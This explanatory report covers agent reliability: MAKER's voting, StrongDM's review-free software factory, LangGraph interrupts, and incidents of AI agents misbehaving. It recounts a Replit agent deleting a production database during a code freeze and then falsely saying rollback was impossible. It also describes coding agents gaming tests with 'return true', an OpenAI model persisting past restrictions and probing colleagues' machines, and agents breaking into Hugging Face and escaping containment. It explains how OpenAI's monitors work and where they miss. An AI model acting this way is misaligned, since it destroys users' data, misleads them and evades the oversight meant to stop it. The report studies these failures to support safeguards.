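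To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers varied the share of wrong totals in the history. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which shows that length alone does some harm. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect over 100 turns when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong totals rose.

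Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models learn largely by predicting likely continuations of text. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

The reasoning models in this test, all from the Qwen3 family, did not show the effect even when every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct results, which may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they started each turn without it. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling them to recheck earlier totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled up their input and their accuracy collapsed sooner.

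Removing old turns worked better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its prompt contained only the most recent turns, and it did better with fewer of them. MAKER goes further by including only the last accepted move and the current position in each prompt, so replies that lost a vote never appear in a later one. But this works only if the current position contains everything the model needs. A refund agent whose prompt left out an earlier email from the customer could easily make more mistakes.

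The effect probably extends beyond adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three more realistic tests. They estimated that a similar pattern occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in the ALFWorld house game. They caution that whether a step in these tests was correct is often a matter of judgement.

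They also tried majority voting, but it helped only slightly, which seems at odds with MAKER's success. One likely reason is that they had Gemma3 12B answer without writing out any reasoning. Models that answered this way failed almost immediately when given two words per turn, and voting doesn't help when a model is usually wrong. The samples for each turn also shared the same history, including any errors in it. MAKER's model wrote out its working before each move and saw almost no history, so its votes were more accurate and less likely to repeat an earlier mistake.

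### How far the method reaches

Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting. The researchers supplied the correct procedure, so the model never had to make a plan. Cognizant describes the achievement as executing "a known plan" and names creative reasoning as the next step. Each move had exactly one right answer, so replies were easy to compare. No move affected anything outside the software, so a wrong reply did no harm while the voting continued.

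A short conventional program can solve the same puzzle without a language model. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, published three months before MAKER appeared, Brooker (2025) described having an AI coding tool called Kiro build a Towers of Hanoi game. He argued that what systems built with language models can do matters more than what the models can do alone. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the puzzle and say they chose it to test whether very long runs are possible. That is reasonable, but somebody who needed the solution would do better to write the program.

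The shop that handles refunds could use voting for some of its steps. Voting would work well for finding the order number in an email, which has one right answer, but less well for writing the reply, because two good replies rarely use the same words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model can make mistakes too. And if a customer has two recent orders and doesn't say which one she means, every sample lacks that information. The samples might all choose the newer order, but somebody would still have to ask her to know whether that was right.

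The samples must only propose a payment, and the software must wait for the vote before making it, or the customer could get three refunds. The software must then check that the payment went through. MAKER could start the next move from the position in the model's reply because nothing else could move the disks, but a shop's records can change for many other reasons.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps also make a system safer, because a model call given only one step is easier to restrict and audit, and separate calls have less opportunity to cooperate on something harmful. This is plausible, but a reviewer who sees one step at a time can miss a pattern across many steps, such as repeated refunds to the same person.

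The researchers also tested a version of MAKER that had to find its own steps. For multiplication, it asked the model for several ways to split the problem into two simpler parts and combine their answers. It chose among these proposals by a vote across further model calls, then repeated the process on each part until the parts were simple enough to solve directly. With enough votes, it got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This removes the need for a supplied plan, at least in arithmetic. But each problem still had one right answer, and a wrong answer did no damage.

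Work published in 2026 supports MAKER's general design more than it tests its limits. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, a theoretical paper, treats MAKER as a large-scale example of its principle of dividing a task into small claims and cross-checking them, though it calls the match "structural rather than mechanism-level". The paper's theory covers local checks that can be trusted when they confirm a claim. A vote among samples doesn't guarantee this, so the theory doesn't solve the problem of samples sharing the same error.

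That problem matters beyond MAKER. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveys systems in which several model agents exchange arguments before settling on an answer. Majority voting is the most common way to choose the answer, at 46.4%, while having a judge evaluate the arguments accounts for 13.4%. Agents in a debate read each other's arguments before they vote, so one persuasive mistake can win several votes. Several of MAKER's samples misread the same peg at step 10,241 even though none had access to the others.

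## How StrongDM writes software without human code review

MAKER could settle each move by a vote because each move had one right answer. Most software has no single right answer, since two programs can do the same job with different code. At most software companies, a second programmer therefore reads each change before it goes into the product. A team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access a company's computer systems, skips this step. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules: humans must not write code, and they must not review it. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025.

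### What people write at the start

Suppose the team wants to add a feature that removes an employee's access to her company's Slack channels and Google Drive files when she leaves. The feature is invented, but the steps below follow StrongDM's descriptions of its method.

StrongDM's *The Principles* says the work begins with a "seed", which can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. An unattended run needs more than a rough idea. StrongDM's *Shift Work* distinguishes interactive work, in which a person and a model go back and forth until they agree on what to build, from fully specified work, which an agent can do from start to finish. One example of a full specification is the published standard for HTTP/2, a protocol for sending web pages. The standard often comes with a set of tests. Another example is an old Java program that agents have to rewrite in Python. Agents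 can run the old program to check what the new one should do in unusual cases.

For the feature about departing employees, people would have to write the answers down. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a guide by a member of the team, recommends a "task packet" that states what should be true when the work is done, what the agents must leave alone, which tools they may use, what evidence they must supply and when they should stop without changing anything. The packet might require access to end within five minutes and forbid the agents from changing how other employees log in.

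People also decide which scenarios the software has to handle. A scenario describes what somebody does with the software from beginning to end. For example, an administrator marks Maria as having left, and Maria then tries to open a shared budget in a browser window where she is still logged in.

### How agents build and test the feature

A program called Attractor runs the coding agents. StrongDM's *Attractor* describes it as a graph of steps, each with its own prompt, such as "implement the functionality". The conditions for moving from one step to another are written in ordinary language, and a model decides whether the work meets them. If the feature fails validation, the agents go back and try again. The possible steps are therefore set in advance, as in a chain, but a model chooses which one comes next. Attractor also saves checkpoints, so an interrupted run can resume.

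At first the team relied on conventional tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the right result. The agents found shortcuts, such as McCarthy's example of code that consists of "return true". If a test checks whether Maria's access is gone, this code passes without removing anything. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code when both are in the same place.

In response, the team often stored scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents couldn't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to check later whether a model has learned anything general. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, likens the arrangement to hiring outside testers.

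Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same scenario can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all attempts, across all scenarios, that a model judges would probably satisfy the user. An average like this can hide a serious fault. If 39 of 40 scenarios always work and one always fails, the score is 97.5%, even if the failure is that Maria can still read the budget.

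### Simulated copies of outside services

Testing the feature on real Slack and Google accounts would be slow, because the services limit how many requests a program can make, and risky, because a faulty version might lock out current employees. The team had agents build imitations of Slack, Google Drive, Google Docs, Google Sheets, Jira (which tracks tasks) and Okta (which manages logins). It calls them digital twins.

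As Willison understood it, the team gave its agents a service's public documentation and had them write a program that responds to requests in the same way, with simple screens for using it. To make each copy accurate, Taylor aimed for it to work with all of the most popular code libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour.

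The twins let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and repeat any of them under the same conditions. Willison saw a copy of Slack in which simulated new employees introduced themselves and would soon need access to various systems. For Maria's case, a scenario could create a thousand employees, remove one, and check that she lost her access and the other 999 kept theirs. It could also make the simulated Slack stop responding halfway through, which would be hard to arrange with the real Slack.

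### What decides that the work is done

The loop runs until the held-out scenarios "pass (and stay passing)", according to *The Principles*, which sets no required score. Repeated passes matter because a faulty version can pass once by luck. Suppose each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing every scenario. If the agents produce 20 such versions, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. If a version must pass three times in a row, and the rounds are independent, the chance falls to about 2%.

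Repeated runs won't reveal a fault that no scenario tests. Using held-out scenarios to decide when to stop is also a problem, because the agents get feedback on their failures and, over many rounds, can adapt the code to scenarios they have never seen. A separate set, used only once before release, would give a fairer estimate of how well the code works.

The guide lists four ways a run can end. The agent can deliver a validated change, report that no change is needed, report a technical failure worth retrying, or hand the task to a person because it can't proceed safely without clarification. The second ending exists because an agent that receives a ticket about a nonexistent bug may invent one and fix it. A finished change should arrive with the plan, the failing run from before the change, the passing run from after it, and a note about anything still uncertain, but nobody has to read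 the code before it goes to customers.

The guide favors letting routine changes through automatically and having risky ones wait for a person. *Attractor Spec*, the specification for the program that runs the agents, also allows a run to pause while a person chooses what happens next. So the ban on human code review doesn't require every run to finish without stopping for a person.

### What replaces the person

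Human code reviewers catch mistakes and keep dangerous ones from reaching real users. StrongDM instead catches mistakes with checks that are easy to repeat thousands of times, and it runs the software in a simulated environment where mistakes do no harm.

McCarthy says that errors used to pile up over long coding runs until the program stopped working, and that this changed with a version of Claude released in October 2024. Better models help, and so do good checks. If each change to a program has a 5% chance of introducing a fault, the chance that the program has no faults after 100 changes is only 0.6%. If the scenarios catch 90% of the faults, and the agents repair those without adding new ones, the chance rises to 61%. If the scenarios catch only half, it is 8%. The quality of the checks matters a great deal, and so does their independence from whatever caused the mistakes.

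The simulated world works so well here because the agents are making a program, which doesn't have to affect anyone until testing is over. The refund shop could build a copy of its payment service and have its agent practise on invented customers, but after that the agent would still have to pay real people in every run, and a mistake could cost money immediately.

### Costs and results

McCarthy writes that if a team hasn't spent at least $1,000 per engineer on tokens today, its factory "has room for improvement". He gives this as a target and not as a report of actual spending. Willison calculates that meeting it would add $20,000 a month per engineer, and he finds the method far less interesting at that price. He uses a $200 monthly subscription for his own experiments, though he doesn't have simulated testers running day and night.

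Three months after it started, the team could show Willison working copies of about six services and a swarm of simulated testers. It has since released CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines of code that stores agents' conversation histories. It also released Attractor as three documents with no code, for other people to give to their own coding agents.

The agents can produce substantial software, but there is little evidence of how reliable it is. McCarthy gives no defect rate, count of security flaws or comparison with a team that reviews its code. Willison attended a demonstration by invitation and bases the rest of his account largely on what the team has written. An independent group could learn a lot by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the scenarios catch.

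### What the checks could miss

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that a model that judges code may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Much of the value of a human tester comes from having different assumptions from the programmer's. Suppose the specification says "remove her access" and both models take this to mean closing Maria's account. Neither notices that she can still open the budget through a link that works without an account. More attempts would produce more agreement on the wrong answer, as they could for MAKER on a move that every sample gets wrong.

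StrongDM partly addresses this by using models from different companies. According to its *Weather Report* (2026), in February 2026 it preferred to have an OpenAI model write code and Anthropic's Opus criticise it. That probably helps, but models from different companies can still misread the same ambiguous sentence. A stronger reply is that many checks don't need a model's judgement. Ordinary software can try the link and see whether the budget opens, although somebody still has to think of that check.

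The twins have a similar weakness. If Slack's documentation is wrong, the feature and the copy of Slack may contain the same mistake, and every scenario will pass. Comparing the copy with the real service can reveal the mistake, but only in behaviour that somebody checks. The guide also warns that a twin can drift from the real service over time.

A specification can also leave out something important. *Shift Work* itself points out that a few sentences can describe a plausible copy of Instagram, but most of the technical difficulty lies in things they don't mention, such as security and handling huge numbers of users. For Maria, the specification might not say what happens to files that only she could open. The guide requires the system to fetch the missing context or stop. This works when the agent notices the gap. A human reviewer might also miss it, but she may remember a customer who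 complained about lost files last year.

If Maria keeps her access and leaks the budget, the customer will want to know who is responsible. Stanford Law School argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work, and that blame could fall on the engineers, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Customers have no standard for judging a satisfaction score, and software contracts still contain "as is" disclaimers from when people wrote and reviewed the code. The guide accepts that people are "still on the hook" for what they release. That is the right attitude, but it doesn't settle who pays. Stanford Law School raises the possibility of a warranty tied to satisfaction scores or the accuracy of the twins, although insurers have no category for such a product.

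The same essay raises the concern that engineers who stop reading code will lose the skills to understand a serious failure. They could ask an agent to investigate, but would then have to decide whether to believe its explanation.

### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a broader case for keeping people involved. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and they sort systems into five levels according to how much the model controls:

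| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of the developer's paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

The researchers gathered claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They grouped the claims under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how the benefits and risks for each value would change as a system became more autonomous. Some benefits grow because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But an inaccurate model does more damage when it controls more steps, and actions that seem safe individually can combine into something harmful.

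Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at the top level because developers control what code an agent can use at the other four and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code might create a security hole that no developer foresaw. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They recommend semi-autonomous agents that people can reliably override. Some researchers hope that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

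Whether StrongDM's agents count as fully autonomous depends on which of the paper's definitions applies. Its table of levels counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would cover most coding agents, even one that needs a person's approval for every command. Elsewhere, the researchers define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition might exclude an agent confined to a copy of Slack, and it fits their argument better, because the danger comes from an agent escaping its limits.

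The paper lists risks without measuring them, so it can't show how much a particular check reduces them, or how often people would have made the same mistakes. The claim that more autonomy brings more risk is convincing if everything else stays equal, but StrongDM is betting that it won't, because the money and effort saved on review can go into far more testing. Nobody has published figures that would show whether the extra testing makes up for the added risk.

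### Mollick's facilitator

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies how people work with AI, thinks StrongDM's approach can make sense for software, where it is relatively clear whether something works, but he doesn't think most organisations should copy it. *Agency and Agents*, his August 2026 essay on his site One Useful Thing, opens with a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so the incident also shows that mistakes don't always stay inside a test environment. Mollick focuses instead on the fact that none of the agents had been set up to ask a person for anything.

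People call a fully automated workplace a "dark factory" because machines can work with the lights off. Mollick and his research partner, Lilach Mollick, propose a "Twilight Factory", where agents do most of the work but contact people when it would help. One agent organises the work, and a separate facilitator agent decides when to involve a person.

The facilitator would ask for approval before an agent spent money, contacted outsiders or used sensitive material. Mollick once had two agents help with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague of his. He had earlier given it permission to send email but didn't expect this. The facilitator would also look for people with expertise, so for the feature about departing employees, it might ask an administrator what usually goes wrong when somebody leaves.

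The other two reasons apply even when the agents would have done an acceptable job alone. The first is that people add variety. Mollick and colleagues found that AI systems generated more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but the AI's ideas were very similar to each other. Better prompting brought the variety close to the human level, though people still had kinds of ideas that the AI didn't. The second is that some decisions are interesting. If agents make all of those and leave people with approvals and failures, work becomes duller, and people stop developing the judgement they need to supervise agents.

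Chow's reject option can't account for these last two reasons, because it refers a case to a person only when the machine is likely to be wrong. A facilitator would have to estimate what a person might add, which is harder to measure than an error rate. The essay reports no trial of a facilitator, and one could be as badly calibrated as any monitor. Fixed rules should therefore still decide when to ask for approval, and the facilitator could decide when to ask for other input, since failing to ask for a fresh idea does much less damage than failing to ask before sending money. It is also unclear who would fund the interruptions, and a reader commented under the essay that managers have no motivation to preserve the enjoyable parts of work if doing so makes automation less efficient.

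## Replit and OpenAI agents that continued when they should have stopped

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent belonged to Replit, an online service where people build software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He posted about the project on X almost daily, so the order of events is fairly clear, although The Stack points out that he didn't publish his exact prompts.

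### How the database disappeared

Lemkin's first days with Replit went well, and on 16 July he called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. His mood changed the next day. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his complaint that the agent kept hiding bugs behind made-up data and false test results.

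The agent had also been ignoring code freezes, periods when nobody is supposed to change a program. In an 18 July post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had still improved the app's core pages the day before. Then the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data.

Lemkin apparently found out when he returned for a new session. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent told him that the database had worked at his last login and now appeared empty. When he asked whether it had deleted everything without permission during a freeze, it said yes. It said some database queries had returned nothing, and it had then run a command that replaced the existing tables with empty ones. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and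 at least 1,196 companies.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. It claimed that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, didn't work for databases and that every version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. He resumed work on 19 July, and on 20 July the agent broke another freeze, seconds after he had posted that nobody could enforce one on Replit.

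Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that day. He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "unacceptable". He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, as NDTV reported.

### What the agent wrote afterwards

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list that included "I panicked instead of thinking". It rated the damage 95 out of 100 when asked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

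These answers are weak evidence about the cause, because the agent's explanation was only a plausible continuation of the conversation, and Lemkin's question already contained the accusation. The agent also wrongly claimed to have destroyed months of work, when Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days. Its false claim about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because he might have given up on data that was still there.

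Masad confirmed the deletion, but it is less clear why the queries came back empty. The app might have been searching for the wrong thing, or an earlier command might have damaged the data. A log of the commands would be more reliable than the agent's account. Lemkin similarly told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

### Where a stop could have prevented the loss

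The freeze should have stopped the agent, but it existed only as text in the model's input. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters in its own account of the incident. Repeating an instruction may make a model more likely to follow it, but the model can still disobey. If Replit's software had held every change until Lemkin lifted the freeze, one warning would have been enough.

When the queries came back empty, it was a good time for the agent to ask Lemkin what to do. It could have told him that it expected over a thousand records and found none, and he would have needed a minute to answer. But an agent stops at this point only if its model treats a strange result as a reason to ask, and Replit's agent seems to have treated it as something to fix.

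Even if the agent didn't ask, a rule could have required approval for any command that deletes tables. Such commands are rare enough in a small project that Lemkin would probably have read the approval request. If he had been away, the run would have paused until he returned, which would have done little harm during a freeze.

A monitor could also have checked the command against the freeze and paused the run. Lemkin could hardly have interrupted it himself, because a command like this can finish in seconds and he seems to have been between sessions.

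Testing and the live app also used the same database, which SaaStr admits its team never imagined. If the agent had worked on a copy, and only Lemkin could move changes to the live database, the same command would have destroyed only test data. This was the most important missing protection because it works even when the model ignores every instruction.

### What Replit changed

Replit started adding that gate within days. Digital Watch reported in *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* that separate development and production databases were in beta by 24 July. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can view live data only through a read-only copy.

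Changes to the database's structure, such as adding or removing a column, still reach the live version when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy, and applies them only after the user approves. This is a sensible place to ask, but someone who has never worked with a database may not know what they are agreeing to. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, Replit drops the column's data.

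The restriction also covers only the database that Replit manages. According to the documentation, users can connect an app to an outside database. An agent that can use that connection might still be able to damage live data there.

SaaStr reports that Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation, so that it could suggest a rollback instead of claiming that none existed. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide already described the rollback function and said that it included database changes. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now describes automatic checkpoints that save the code, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. These make many mistakes reversible, but going back to yesterday's checkpoint also discards whatever customers have entered today, if their data is in the same database.

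Masad answered the complaints about freezes with a planning-only mode, which Replit (2025) announced on 5 September, seven weeks after the deletion. In *Plan Mode*, the agent can discuss the project and write a list of tasks, but it can't change code or data until the user clicks "Start building". The user has an enforceable freeze while she stays in that mode. However, she can't freeze part of a project while the agent works on the rest, and approving a list of tasks isn't the same as approving each command the agent later runs. SaaStr had doubted from the start that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

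### OpenAI's long-running model

Replit could block its agent's access to the live database because the agent doesn't need that access to build an app. An agent that works on an open-ended problem for days may need much wider access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed for this kind of work. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

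Earlier models that met a restriction stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behavior. Staff noticed it because the company had limited the model to internal use and was monitoring it. OpenAI then paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access.

The earlier models' tendency to give up was a safeguard that developers didn't have to build. Persistence helps make a model useful on long tasks, so developers can't count on future models giving up and have to build in stopping conditions themselves.

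### New tests and better memory for instructions

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests that put the model back into the kind of situation where it went wrong and check what it does. Ordinary tests tend to be shorter than real work and can't cover every situation that comes up in use. Replit could recreate its own incident by giving its agent a copy of a project, declaring a freeze, making a query return nothing, and counting how often the agent changes the data.

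OpenAI reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures. The tests can't reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, which is one reason to start with a small, monitored release.

The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It trained the new model to remember them, and reports that the model then kept to what users wanted for longer. This addresses the problem Summer Yue had when her email agent lost the instruction to ask before acting. The training may not have helped Lemkin as much, because his agent could repeat the instruction when he questioned it, which suggests the text was still available and the model had not followed it.

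Training makes a failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. By the p^n formula, a model that follows an instruction at 99.9% of steps has only a 37% chance of following it at all 1,000 steps of a run, so long runs also need a check outside the model.

### A monitor that reads the whole run

Safeguards that check one action at a time can miss a harmful combination of acceptable ones. Suppose an agent reorganising a customer database copies the customer table under a temporary name, which is a sensible precaution. It then deletes the original, which seems safe because there is a copy. Two hours later it deletes the temporary tables as routine cleanup, and the customer data is lost. Somebody who saw only the last command would probably allow it, because they wouldn't know that the original no longer existed.

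Reading a file or opening a connection is usually harmless, but it may be one step towards something the user has forbidden. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole run and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who checks what happened and can let the run continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions easier to review, since a run may contain hours of work that the user hasn't followed.

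Pausing is most valuable before an irreversible action. In one case, a user had told a model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for a public competition were to submit entries on GitHub. The model submitted a public entry. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Asking the user which instruction to follow would have prevented this.

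Rereading the whole run at every check can take a lot of computation. If each step adds 500 tokens to the record and the monitor rereads everything after each of 1,000 steps, it processes about 250 million tokens, compared with half a million if it reads each step once. Checking every 50 steps reduces the total to about five million, but the agent can then take up to 49 more steps before the monitor detects a problem. These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its monitor rereads the record. A developer could combine frequent checks of single actions with occasional checks of the whole run.

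### What happened when OpenAI replayed earlier cases

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of internal situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be minor.

That judgement seems generous for one of the missed actions. Every command the model ran was getting stuck, so it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect and did no harm, but a monitor that misses such a command might also miss one that works. In another case, the model explored other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

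The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which doesn't report the most important numbers: how many cases it replayed, what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and how often they paused a run that was going well. Even a perfect score on a small set would be weak evidence. If the monitor caught 20 serious cases out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in seven at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI adds that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. The cases also came from the period that prompted the new safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how the monitor would handle new kinds of cases.

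OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI may not know about violations the monitor missed. The monitor's first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt people less often. The company hasn't published a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how much work the monitor creates for users.

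### Later incidents

Within a month, OpenAI was expanding its monitoring again. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of two developments that showed the growing risks of more capable systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the monitoring system that followed. It covers all reinforcement learning runs on OpenAI's most advanced models, all evaluations of those models, and internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. One layer checks the model's internal activity for warning patterns. Other models review its reasoning and tool calls, and investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

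OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face case with this system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to prevent the break-in, but the figures again come from OpenAI, which already knew what it was looking for.

In September, a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take over 100 actions in those 18 minutes. The kill switch, the control meant to shut the model down, also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

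## How LangGraph pauses a run and resumes it

Several safeguards in the Replit and OpenAI cases pause a run until a person answers. This is easy if the person is at the keyboard, but a manager may take all weekend to reply, and by then the server may have restarted and the program that asked the question may have stopped. To continue the run, the software needs a saved record of it and a way to match the answer to that record. LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain for building chains and agents, provides both.

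### Steps, state and checkpoints

In LangGraph, a developer divides the work into steps called nodes. Each node is ordinary code that may call a model. The nodes and the connections between them form a graph. LangChain's *Thinking in LangGraph* builds a customer-support agent whose nodes read an email, classify it, search the documentation, record a bug, draft a reply, ask a person to review it, and send it. Some connections are fixed, so classification always follows reading. Others depend on the result, so a draft about a billing problem goes to a person, while a simple one is sent without review.

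The nodes share a state, which is a set of values that any of them can read and update. For a refund, it would include the customer's email, the order number and the amount. LangChain advises developers to store what later steps will need and compute everything else on demand.

In each round of work, LangGraph runs every node that is due, in parallel if there are several, and then saves the state in a checkpoint. A graph with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*: an empty one, one with the input, and one after each node. Every checkpoint carries a thread ID, which the application uses to find the run again. The checkpoints have to be in a database, because a restart would erase anything held only in the program's memory.

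By default, LangGraph saves checkpoints in the background while the next step runs, so a crash can lose the latest one. It can also save only when the run ends, fails or pauses. This is faster, but a crash partway through then leaves no record of what the agent did since the run started or last resumed. In the strictest mode, according to LangChain's *Durable execution*, LangGraph finishes each save before starting the next step. The Python edition does this, but in the JavaScript edition the mode with the same name lets the next step start before the save is complete.

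### Pausing a refund for a manager

Suppose a customer, Ana Costa, asks for a €400 refund and the shop's agent may pay only €100 without approval. In simplified code, the steps might look like this:

```
prepare_payment:
    amount = refund owed on the order
    save request ID, customer and amount in the state
    if amount > €100: go to ask_manager
    otherwise: go to pay

ask_manager:
    answer = interrupt(customer, amount, reason, evidence)
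    if answer is "refuse": end the run
    if answer is a new amount: save it in the state
    go to pay

pay:
    payment_service.pay(customer, amount, key = request ID)
    go to reply
```

When `ask_manager` reaches the interrupt call, LangGraph saves the state, stops the run and returns the question to the program that started it. That program has to alert the manager, for example by email. When she answers, the program starts the graph again with the same thread ID and her answer. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs `ask_manager` again, and this time the interrupt call returns the answer instead of stopping the run.

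If the manager approves, the agent pays €400. If she enters €360, it pays that instead. If she refuses, the run ends and she deals with Ana herself. LangChain's support agent works the same way when a person rejects a draft.

The software should check an edited amount before using it. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes how a developer can specify the form of the answer, so that entering text instead of a number causes an error and the manager can try again. One way of specifying the form doesn't check the answer, so developers need to know which method they are using. The shop also needs its own rule that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid. Otherwise, a manager who types 4000 by mistake could cause a much bigger problem than the agent would have.

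LangGraph's interrupt call pauses a step by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use to report errors. Developers often write code that catches every exception so that a small fault doesn't stop the program. If that code surrounds the interrupt call, it catches this exception too and the run doesn't pause, so a payment on the next line would go out without approval.

### How a customer gets paid twice

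A resumed step starts again from its first line, not from the line where it stopped. In the code above this does no harm, because `ask_manager` does nothing before the interrupt. But suppose Ana's €400 consists of a €40 delivery charge and a €360 coffee machine, and the developer puts both payments in one step:

```
refund:
    payment_service.pay(customer, €40)
    answer = interrupt("Also refund €360 for the machine?")
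    if answer is "approve": payment_service.pay(customer, €360)
```

The agent pays Ana €40 and pauses. When the manager answers, the step starts again and pays Ana another €40. If the manager approved, the agent then pays €360, so Ana receives €440 in total. If the manager refused, Ana still receives €80 instead of €40. A second question in the same step would add another €40, because each answer restarts the step.

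The simplest fix is to put the €40 payment in its own step before the question. LangGraph then saves a checkpoint between the two steps, so resuming doesn't repeat the payment. The developer could also move the payment after the interrupt, but then Ana would have to wait for her delivery charge until the manager answers. The same problem can affect an email alert to the manager. If the step containing the interrupt sends the email first, she gets a second one as soon as she answers.

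Reordering doesn't protect against a crash. If the payment service sends €360 and the shop's server fails before LangGraph saves the next checkpoint, the saved state still lists the payment as unfinished, and LangGraph will make it again. To prevent this, the agent can send a unique key with the payment. If the service receives the same key twice, it doesn't pay again.

LangChain's *Fault tolerance* warns against creating the key in the step that pays. If the first attempt crashed before saving its key, the second would create a different one, and the service would treat the two requests as separate payments. The key has to come from something already saved, such as the ID of the refund request. The order number would be a poor choice because a customer who returns two items from one order is owed two refunds.

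Keys work only if the payment service supports them. For card charges and other actions that are unsafe to repeat, AWS recommends a different setting, which makes the software try once and never retry. A crash can then leave the customer unpaid, so somebody has to check. With either method, a missing confirmation doesn't prove the payment failed. LangChain advises treating the result as unknown and checking the payment's status with the service before doing anything else.

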